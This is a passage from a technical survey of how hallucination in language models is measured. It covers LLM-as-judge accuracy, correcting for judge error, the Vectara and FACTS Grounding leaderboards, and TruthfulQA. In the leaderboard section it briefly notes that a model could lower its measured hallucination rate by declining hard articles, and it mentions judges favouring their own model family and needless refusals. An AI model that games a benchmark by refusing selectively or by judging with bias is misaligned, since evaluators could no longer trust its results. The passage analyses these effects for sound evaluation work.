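| HHEM-2.1-Open | 64.4 / 67.7 | 52.6 / 66.7 | 65.8 / 67.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.4 / 73.3 | 55.7 / 60.1 | 73.5 / 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 82.6 / 75.7 | 65.9 / 65.3 | 76.6 / 73.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 79.8 / 74.6 | 68.8 / 67.4 | 75.0 / 72.1 |

Checking claims separately improved HHEM's results, especially on FaithBench, but lowered the average for the other three judges. The prompt also changed for the two language models, so splitting may not be the only cause. Disagreements among detectors, including HHEM and GPT-4o, determined which articles went into FaithBench, and this may have lowered those two judges' scores there.

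The best average balanced accuracy for any method and prompt was 77.4%, for GPT-4o with a different prompt. A judge with that balanced accuracy has a sensitivity and specificity that add up to about 1.55, so the difference it records between two models would be only about 55% of the true difference, assuming it is equally accurate on both. Newer judges may do better, but researchers would need to check them against human labels too.

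A detector's score also depends on where the test hallucinations came from. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a detector and measured its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of its flags that were right) and recall (the share of hallucinations it caught). It scored 99.6% on HaluEval, whose hallucinations come from a model told to produce them, but only 66–69% on sets with natural hallucinations. A near-perfect score on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on real answers. Chen and colleagues also found that asking a language model for a label was competitive with more specialized detectors.

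### Showing the judge annotated answers

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve on these methods with FaithJudge, which gives a language model human-labelled examples for the same source. When the judge evaluates one of the ten FaithBench summaries of an article, it also receives the other nine, with the spans annotators marked and the labels they chose.

With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (81% sensitivity) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones (87% specificity). More examples mainly increased its sensitivity and slightly reduced its specificity. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, the gain was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

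FaithJudge handled benign hallucinations inconsistently, flagging 34 of 84. A strict faithfulness criterion would flag all of them, and a factual correctness criterion would flag almost none. A hallucination rate from FaithJudge therefore does not fully match either definition, and the size of the mismatch depends on how often the evaluated model makes true additions.

FaithJudge needs annotated answers to the same source, which is its main practical limit. The method suits a fixed test that researchers run on many models, but a company monitoring answers about new documents would first have to pay people to label some of those answers. Part of the improvement may come from examples that point out the particular mistakes models tend to make about each article.

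The choice of judge can have a large effect on the measured hallucination rate. Tamber and colleagues ran FaithJudge with three different judge models on the same 511 responses by o3-mini. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged hallucinations in 29 responses (5.7%), o3-mini itself in 64 (12.5%) and Llama 4 Maverick in 94 (18.4%).

### The criterion in the judge's instructions

Judges can also disagree with people by applying a different definition. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 900 answers that three small open models gave to 300 questions. One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where necessary, and a second independently labelled 300 of them.

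The two annotators agreed on 271 of those 300 answers, or 90.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.808, with chance agreement of about 50%.

Seven language models then judged the answers against short reference answers. One prompt used faithfulness to the reference as the criterion and prohibited outside knowledge. Another used factual correctness and explicitly allowed true additions. In the table, results for the faithfulness prompt are before each arrow and those for the factual-correctness prompt are after it. Kappa is the mean over the three answering models, and the percentages combine all 900 answers.

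| Judge | Kappa with annotator | Factually correct answers flagged | Factually wrong answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
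| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

The factual-correctness prompt improved average agreement for every judge, although Llama-3-8B began accepting most of the wrong answers. In a separate experiment with GPT-5-mini, most of the improvement came from changing the definition, and rewriting the prompt as a more detailed decision procedure made little difference.

An entailment model with a threshold of 0.5 did even worse than the language models given the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 468 of the 499 factually correct answers, or 94%. The short reference answers did not contain enough information to support most full-sentence answers.

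To test whether additions were causing the false positives, Valjakka and colleagues took answers that both annotators had labelled as sound and used another language model to delete everything except the core answer. A human check left 138 pairs of full and shortened answers. GPT-5-mini, with the faithfulness prompt, flagged 52.9% of the full answers and 23.2% of the shortened ones. The deleted material included hedges and general caveats as well as true facts, so true additions alone do not explain the drop. The false positives on the shortened answers must have other causes.

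Valjakka and colleagues wanted to measure factual correctness in open-domain answers, whereas a judge of closed-domain answers should flag any claim that the source doesn't support, even a true one. The fact that GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the answers is therefore not evidence that it is bad at judging faithfulness. It may have followed the strict definition more literally than Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged only 17% of the same answers. Determining which judge was closer to the intended definition would require human labels for faithfulness, which the study did not collect.

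Their results show that two strong models can interpret the same written definition very differently, which can also happen when a passage is supplied. Researchers therefore need to validate a judge against people who apply the researchers' intended definition. The three most accurate judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, so answer length could matter in closed-domain tests too.

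When the question is narrow, an automatic judge can agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of incorrect citations, asked Llama 3.1 70B specific questions about whether a source supported a statement. On a sample of 100 judgments, the average kappa was 0.68 between the model and people, compared with 0.71 between two people. This is encouraging for claim-by-claim checking, but the sample is too small to establish that the model is as reliable as a person.

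### How judge errors change the recorded rate

The formula for errors by human raters applies equally to automatic judges. If p is the true hallucination rate, s the judge's sensitivity and t its specificity, the recorded rate is

q = s·p + (1 − t)(1 − p).

The first term is the hallucinated answers the judge catches, and the second is the sound answers it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and new training cuts a model's true hallucination rate from 10% to 5%.

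| True rate | Correct flags | False flags | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 × 10% = 8% | 0.1 × 90% = 9% | 17% |
| 5% | 0.8 × 5% = 4% | 0.1 × 95% = 9.5% | 13.5% |

The recorded rate falls by only a fifth. A model that never hallucinated would still have a recorded rate of 10%, so a judge like this distinguishes poorly between good models and excellent ones.

The same problem would affect the rates in RAGTruth's question-answering part if a judge with FaithJudge's sensitivity and specificity on FaithBench replaced the human labellers. GPT-4's measured rate would rise from 4.4% to about 16%, and the smallest Llama 2 model's would fall from 51.2% to about 48%, so a nearly twelvefold difference would look threefold.

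These examples assume that the judge is equally accurate on every model. If it is not, its errors can reverse a ranking. In the example below, the judge's sensitivity is 0.8 for both models, but it wrongly flags more of the second model's sound answers.

| Model | True rate | Specificity | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.95 | 4% + 4.75% = 8.75% |
| B | 4% | 0.88 | 3.2% + 11.5% = 14.7% |

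Model B hallucinates less but appears to hallucinate much more. This could happen if B writes longer answers or paraphrases the source more freely.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in practice. Two language models judged whether answers to biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark were correct. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's labels put it 12.7 points behind and the other's 11.5. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. The test measured accuracy rather than hallucination, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucination labels.

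### Judges from the same model family

A judge may also be more accurate on some models' answers than on others' because it favours its own model family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with judges and answers from four open-weight families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. The judges chose the better of two answers, and no judge evaluated its own answers.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. Every family's judge favoured its own family, by between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma). Comparing how often a judge prefers its own family with how often it prefers others would be misleading, because its family's answers may be better. By that measure,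 the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, at 16 points, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

One likely reason is that text from their own model family was more predictable to the judges. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%, although this does not establish cause and effect. The order of the answers had a larger effect. Swapping the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4% of cases.

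Some judges do not favour their own answers or those of related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers even after controlling for quality, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. It also found that Llama and Mistral models did not favour answers from their own families. In Fiedler's biology example, the judge Gemma 4 31B underrated the Gemma model.

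Most of this evidence is about general preferences or scores. Checking an answer against a source text depends less on taste, so the bias in hallucination labels could be smaller. Tamber and colleagues' comparison comes closest to testing this directly. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each judged all three models' responses, and no model ranked itself higher than both of the others ranked it. But with only three models, the comparison could easily miss a bias of a few points.

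### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the true rate follows from the recorded one. Collecting the terms in p gives

q = (1 − t) + (s + t − 1)·p,

and therefore

p = (q − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1).

This solution requires s + t to be greater than 1, which means the judge is better than chance. For the recorded rate of 13.5%, it gives (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 5%, the true rate. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges.

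In practice, the researcher has to estimate s and t from answers that both people and the judge have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the size of this uncertainty. For hallucination rates, the approximate standard error is

√( q(1 − q)/n + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²·t(1 − t)/m₀ ) / (s + t − 1),

where n is the number of answers that only the judge labels, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and sound answers in the human-labelled sample.

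If the judge from the earlier example labels 1,000 answers and people label another 200 (20 hallucinated, 180 sound), a corrected rate of 10% has a 95% margin of about ±7 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of ±4.2 points, so adding the automatic labels and correcting them in this way makes the estimate worse. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, because a small error in the false-flag rate affects the 90% of answers that are sound. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone only for some combinations of true rate, sensitivity and specificity.

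A method called PPI++ makes better use of both sets of labels. It starts from the rate that people found in their sample and adds

λ × (the judge's rate on the other answers − the judge's rate on the human-labelled sample).

If the judge is poor, the weight λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the same example, the best choice of λ would give a margin of about ±3.6 points, so the 1,000 automatic labels help only a little.

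Estimating the judge's error once and applying the same correction to every model can make a false ranking worse. In the reversed example above, using the average specificity of 0.915 for both models would give corrected rates of about 0.3% for A and 8.7% for B, while the true rates are 5% and 4%.

Fiedler found the same effect in the biology comparison. A shared correction increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points with one judge and from 11.5 to 21.8 with the other. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and making weaker claims if these rates are low or differ substantially between models.

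## Public leaderboards that rank models on faithfulness to a text

A public leaderboard gives many models the same task, uses an automatic judge to label their answers and publishes the results as a ranking. Two leaderboards focus on faithfulness to a supplied text. Vectara, the company behind the HHEM detector, has ranked models on their summaries of articles since 2023. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding has ranked them on long answers to requests about documents since December 2024. The two can rate the same model very differently. In late 2025, Vectara found hallucinations in more than 10% of GPT-5's summaries, about three times the rate of its leading model, while FACTS Grounding placed GPT-5 third out of 15.

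### How Vectara computes its rate

Vectara described the current version of its leaderboard in November 2025. In this version, Vectara prompts models to write a concise, factual summary using only the passage, with the instruction "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The summary must keep the tone of the passage and be no more than a fifth as long. If a model cannot summarize the passage, for example because the text is unreadable, it should reply with a fixed sentence that says so.

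HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so it is the share of attempted summaries that are hallucinations. Vectara also publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length in words.

The answer rate limits how much a model can gain by refusing. Suppose a model summarizes a share A of the articles and hallucinates in a share h of those summaries. If it had summarized every article, its rate would have been somewhere between

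A·h and A·h + (1 − A).

A model with an answer rate of 95% and a hallucination rate of 10% would have hallucinated on between 9.5% and 14.5% of all articles if it had answered every one. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, but a model could still lower its hallucination rate by a few percentage points by declining the hardest articles.

The task is summarization rather than question answering. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the documentation for the earlier version, argues that a model in a RAG system acts as a summarizer of search results. This fairly describes what happens with a broad question, but a question about the notice period in a contract requires the model to find one clause, or to recognize that the contract has none, and a summary tests neither ability. A model can also omit from a summary whatever is hard to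 state accurately. Vectara now has a second leaderboard that includes question answering, for which Tamber and colleagues use FaithJudge, the judge that is given human-labelled answers about the same source.

Vectara sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement recommends both. It has also ranked a model of its own, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which was fifth in August 2025 with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. The company therefore benefits if hallucination looks serious and HHEM is well regarded. This is a good reason to compare HHEM's labels with the results of other judges, though it doesn't make the labels wrong.

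### From short articles to long ones

Until late 2025, Vectara had models summarize 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, with a median length of about 217 words according to Tamber and colleagues. It excluded 169 documents that at least one model rejected because of content filters, and calculated every model's hallucination rate on the remaining 831. By August 2025, the leaders' rates were too close to rank reliably. OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate of 0.8% and GPT-4o had 1.5%, or roughly 7 summaries against 12, a difference that chance could easily explain.

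In November 2025, Vectara introduced a set of 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classes about half of them as highly complex, including an extract from a chip manual about the pins that control how a device starts up. Hallucination rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with length.

The table shows how several models did on each set. The November announcement gives exact rates for only two of them.

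| Model | Short articles, August 2025 | New set, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% (lowest) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Above 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% with high reasoning, 4.9% with minimal | Above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | Above 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not tested | 13.6% |

Models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM came close behind Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With more than 7,000 articles, the 95% margins of error are about ±0.4 points for Flash-Lite and ±0.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between those two models.

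Some rankings reversed when the test set changed. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did slightly better than Flash-Lite on the short articles and at least three times worse on the new set. The longer articles could explain this, but so could the prompt, which Vectara changed at the same time. The old prompt told the model to stick to the passage but didn't forbid inference or set a maximum length. It is unclear whether the detector also changed, because Vectara's documentation lists the old one as the commercial version of HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues list it as the open version.

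Vectara also stopped restricting the comparison to articles that every model summarized. Each model's rate now covers the articles it attempted, so models that refuse different articles are scored on different sets.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding to test whether answers are both faithful to a document and detailed enough to be useful. It has 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a user's request and an instruction to rely only on the document. People wrote the requests, and the tasks include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting. In one example, the document is about American medical marijuana law and the user asks, "What did the first circuit conclude?" In another, the document compares economic systems and the user asks which famous economists it mentions. The writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics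 or creative writing.

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a revised version that keeps the same examples but changes the judges. Scoring has two parts:

1. Does the answer meet the request? Judges disqualify answers that are too vague or evasive. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails, even though the report supports it.
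2. Does the document support the answer? One unsupported claim is enough to fail the whole answer. Claims that need no support, such as a polite opening, don't count against it.

An answer scores a point only if it passes both parts. The original version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and the revised version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues average the scores across judges to guard against any model's bias towards its own answers.

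According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some of the examples private, so developers cannot train on all of them. Of the 1,719 examples, 860 are public.

These are the highest and lowest scores that Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025:

| Model | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
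| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | ±3.0 |

By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

An answer can fail for being unhelpful as well as for making unsupported claims, so one minus the score is not a hallucination rate. GPT-5's score of 69.6%, for example, does not mean that 30.4% of its answers contained unsupported claims.

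Besides FACTS Grounding, the suite includes a test of factual questions that models answer from memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored far higher than o3 with a document (69.9% to 36.2%) but far lower from memory (30.7% to 57.1%). This is evidence against the claim in Vectara's old documentation that the hallucination rate on summaries is a good guide to how truthful models are overall.

### Where the two rankings agree

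Ten models appear in both Vectara's results on short articles and the revised FACTS Grounding results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, the table uses the latest preview versions in Vectara's results.

| Model | Vectara: hallucination rate | FACTS Grounding: score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning) | 69.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.2% | 58.3% |
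| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.2% | 54.8% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 45.6% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 4.6% | 29.3% |

The two rankings are broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.70 (identical orders would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0). Both place the Gemini models near the top and o3 near the bottom. The main exception is GPT-4.1, which ranks third by Vectara's measure and eighth by the other. Without GPT-4.1, the correlation is 0.88.

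That agreement depends on which GPT-5 result goes into the table. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 4.9% on Vectara's short articles. Using that result would move GPT-5 from second place to ninth and reduce the correlation to 0.45.

Results on Vectara's newer set agree less closely with those on FACTS Grounding. GPT-5, for example, does poorly on the Vectara set but well on FACTS Grounding. But both tests suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was less faithful than some earlier Gemini models. It scored 5.2 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Grounding, which is more than chance would explain, and its hallucination rate on Vectara's newer set was four times that of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

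### What could explain the differences

Document length probably explains part of the change between Vectara's two sets, because rates rose with length within the new set. It explains GPT-5's contrasting results less well, because FACTS Grounding also uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens. But that is only the maximum, and four examples that Cheng and colleagues describe are between about 900 and 2,100 tokens long, so the typical document could still be much shorter than Vectara's.

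The length of the answers matters too, because Vectara's rate is per summary and not per claim. On the short articles, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview had a rate of 16.1% and Google's Gemma 2 9B had 10.1%. But QwQ's summaries averaged 202 words and Gemma's 70. If hallucinations are spread evenly through the text, the chance of at least one in 100 words is

1 − (1 − p)^(100/L),

where p is the hallucination rate and L the average length in words. This gives 8.3% for QwQ and 14.1% for Gemma, which reverses their order.

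Summary length does not account for most of the variation on the short articles, though. The original DeepSeek-R1's summaries averaged 77 words, and 14.3% of them contained hallucinations. Its May 2025 update averaged 139 words, with hallucinations in 7.7% of summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 1.1 2B wrote summaries of almost the same length, but their hallucination rates were 0.7% and 27.8%, respectively.

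Length can matter more on the new set because a fifth of a long article can be thousands of words. If every claim were equally likely to be unsupported, Gemini 3 Pro would have had to make about 4.4 times as many claims per summary as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to produce the gap between their rates of 13.6% and 3.3%. Length seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but a smaller difference in length could still have widened it. Readers can check this against the average summary lengths that Vectara publishes beside the rates.

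The instruction "Do not infer" in Vectara's prompt may also affect the results. From a passage that says the Forth Bridge opened in March 1890, a model could write that the bridge has been in use for over a century. A reader would usually accept that the passage supports this, and the rules of FACTS Grounding don't forbid it, but it breaks Vectara's instruction. The HHEM detector may still accept such an obvious inference, because it scores the summary against the article. To measure the instruction's effect, researchers could run the same models on the same articles with and without it, and have people sort the flagged claims into inferences and inventions.

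Vectara does not test whether a summary is useful, so a vague but accurate summary can pass, whereas an equally vague answer can fail on FACTS Grounding. This could help explain GPT-4.1's low score, but Cheng and colleagues do not report the two parts of the scoring separately.

The choice of judge also has a large effect on scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists scores of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under the original judges. In the revised version, they scored 74.2% and 69.9%. The examples were the same, so most of the drop of about 14 to 15 points must come from the new judges and their new instructions, unless the model versions also differed substantially. Plotting these scores over time would give the false impression that the models had become less faithful.

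Cheng and colleagues compared the new judges with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published precision and recall imply the following counts:

| Judge | Supported answers passed | Unsupported answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 (83%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 (73%) | 46 of 68 (68%) |

If the judges were equally accurate on every model, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78%, the average of 83% and 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 would be close to that maximum. A model with an unsupported claim in every answer would still score about 42%, because the judges would miss many of the claims. o3 and o4-mini scored below 42%, so either many of their answers failed to meet the request, or the judges were stricter with their answers than with those in the human check. It is therefore hard to interpret a score as the share of a model's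 answers that are faithful, even if the ranking is roughly right.

Favouritism might explain why the judges' own model families took the top four places, but it cannot explain the whole ranking. OpenAI's models also took the bottom two places, even though OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the two judges.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

When Vectara launched its new test set, it noted the poor results of "thinking models", including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all had hallucination rates above 10%. On the earlier test set of short articles, DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 3.9%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same base model, had 14.3%. Qwen2.5-32B had a rate of 3.0%, and the related reasoning model QwQ had 16.1%. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini scored below GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering.

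Other reasoning models do very well. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning, was among the four best models on Vectara's short articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest FACTS Grounding score in December 2025. The University of Hong Kong's *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, which tested 37 models in Chinese, ranked GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode first. That test combined faithfulness with factual correctness, so it is less direct evidence of how faithfully models use a supplied text.

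Comparisons between different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning because the models' training also differed. For example, the March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 had a hallucination rate of 8.0% on the short articles, and the May update of DeepSeek-R1 had 7.7%. The original models had been more than 10 points apart, and that gap disappeared even though R1 still reasoned and V3 did not.

A better test is to change the amount of reasoning within one model. Vectara published results for three such models on the short articles:

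| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4%, 98 words (off) | 4.5%, 100 words (on) |
| GPT-5 | 4.9%, 84 words (minimal) | 1.4%, 96 words (high) |
| o4-mini | 6.8%, 82 words (low) | 5.1%, 79 words (high) |

Reasoning made no difference to Claude's hallucination rate. GPT-5 hallucinated much less with more reasoning, even though its summaries were longer. The difference of 3.5 points is about four times its standard error. The improvement for o4-mini is small enough to be due to chance.

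These results are strong evidence against a general rule that reasoning causes hallucination, but they come from short news articles. The high rates that prompted the claim come from longer, more complex texts, where a model has more chances to connect separate facts and state a conclusion that the text doesn't contain. Training that rewards only correct answers, as in Nie and colleagues' experiments, is another possible cause. To settle the question for long documents, Vectara or another group would need to run the same models on the new set at high and low reasoning settings.

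### A fair comparison of two models

For a particular use, such as answering questions about insurance policies, comparing two models directly is more informative than comparing their places on a public leaderboard. Both models should receive the same questions, documents, prompt and output token limit, and the same judge should label their answers. If the reasoning level is adjustable, the results should state it, because GPT-5's rates on the short articles differed by a factor of 3.5 between settings.

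The exact model version and the test date also matter, so a result labeled only "Gemini 2.5 Pro" or "DeepSeek-V3" is incomplete. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 1.1% on those articles, and the June version had 2.6%. The rate for DeepSeek-V3 doubled between its original release and its March update.

Suppose models A and B each receive 1,000 questions about different documents, and the passage contains the answer in every case. Both models answer 960 of the questions, and the judge labels those answers as follows:

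| | B sound | B hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 865 | 15 |
| A hallucinated | 35 | 45 |

A's hallucination rate is 80 ÷ 960, or 8.3%, and B's is 60 ÷ 960, or 6.3%. Treated as separate samples, the rates differ by 2.1 points with a margin of error of 2.3, which is inconclusive. The exact form of McNemar's test, a paired test, excludes the 910 questions with matching labels and uses only the other 50. A alone hallucinated on 35 of these, and B alone on 15. If the models were equally faithful, each of the 50 questions would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. This is good evidence that B hallucinates less often.

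The other 40 questions could change the conclusion. Suppose B declined all of them and A answered them soundly. If a needless refusal counts as a failure, only B fails on 55 questions and only A fails on 35, so A is the better model. Whether needless refusals should count depends on how the model will be used, as with the instructions that made GPT-5 mini refuse answerable questions. Reporting the answer rate lets readers decide.

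Answer length could also explain B's advantage. If A's answers average six claims and B's average four, and each claim has the same independent chance of being unsupported, answer-level rates of 8.3% and 6.3% imply about 1.4% per claim for A and 1.6% for B, which would make A slightly more faithful per claim. A second run that asks both models for answers of a fixed length would test this.

The paired result depends on 50 questions, so two raters could check the most important labels by reading only 100 answers, without knowing which model wrote them. They should also read a random sample of the other 910 pairs, because the judge may have missed a hallucination by one model and recorded a tie.

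## Truthfulness tests without a source text

If a model names the Forth Bridge's designers from memory, its answer is correct on a general-knowledge test, but the same answer is a hallucination if the model was supposed to answer from a passage that doesn't mention them.

Developers often cite tests without a source text alongside closed-domain tests as evidence of truthfulness. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, reporting its closed-domain hallucination rate beside its TruthfulQA score. Tests without a source text are convenient because nobody has to check long answers against documents. But their scores depend on what a model learned in training and how willing it is to guess, while closed-domain hallucination rates depend mainly on how closely the model keeps to the source text.

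### How TruthfulQA works

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. For example, when asked "What happens if you smash a mirror?", the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. The researchers wanted to measure how often models repeat falsehoods learned by imitating human writing.

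TruthfulQA chose its questions partly by testing them on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then added 380 that had not been tested. This selection makes GPT-3 an unusually weak baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3's average truth score was 0.28 on the untested questions, and the published averages imply about 0.14 on the tested ones. GPT-J, which was not used in the selection, scored 0.29 on the untested questions and about 0.24 on the tested ones.

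Human raters judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative. A model that always gave that reply would be 100% truthful. The table shows why the two ratings belong together:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, standard prompt | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
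| GPT-3 175B, prompt encouraging truthfulness | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% |

The second prompt nearly tripled GPT-3's truthfulness, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 3 percentage points. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model, was just as truthful but far less useful. On a sample of the questions, a person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time and answers that were both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

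TruthfulQA is best known for finding that larger models were less truthful. GPT-3's share of truthful answers fell from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 20.4% at 175 billion. However, the share that were both truthful and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%, so part of the small model's advantage was that it said less. Misconceptions also contributed to the decline. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones.

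### InstructGPT's scores on the two measures

OpenAI published these results in its January 2022 announcement. A higher score is better on TruthfulQA, and a lower hallucination rate is better on closed-domain tasks.

| Model | TruthfulQA score | Closed-domain hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.224 | 41.4% |
| SFT | 0.206 | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT | 0.413 | 17.2% |

The SFT model, trained only on example answers, has the lowest hallucination rate but also the worst TruthfulQA score. Its score is 1.8 points below GPT-3's, a gap that chance could explain on a test of 817 questions. The training cut hallucinations by four-fifths, but there is no sign that it made the model better at avoiding misconceptions.

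A difference in style could produce this reversal. "You will have seven years of bad luck" is short and would be faithful to an article about superstitions, but TruthfulQA counts it as false. InstructGPT's answers are longer and more cautious. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the model sometimes hedged even when a question had a fairly clear answer, perhaps because OpenAI had told its contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. Hedging can keep a model from asserting a misconception, but it also makes answers longer, which tends to raise the closed-domain hallucination rate. OpenAI did not test whether style explains the reversal.

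The size of InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA is also uncertain. The introduction to the preprint says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, which roughly matches the announcement's scores of 0.413 and 0.224. The results section, however, calls the improvement in human ratings "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

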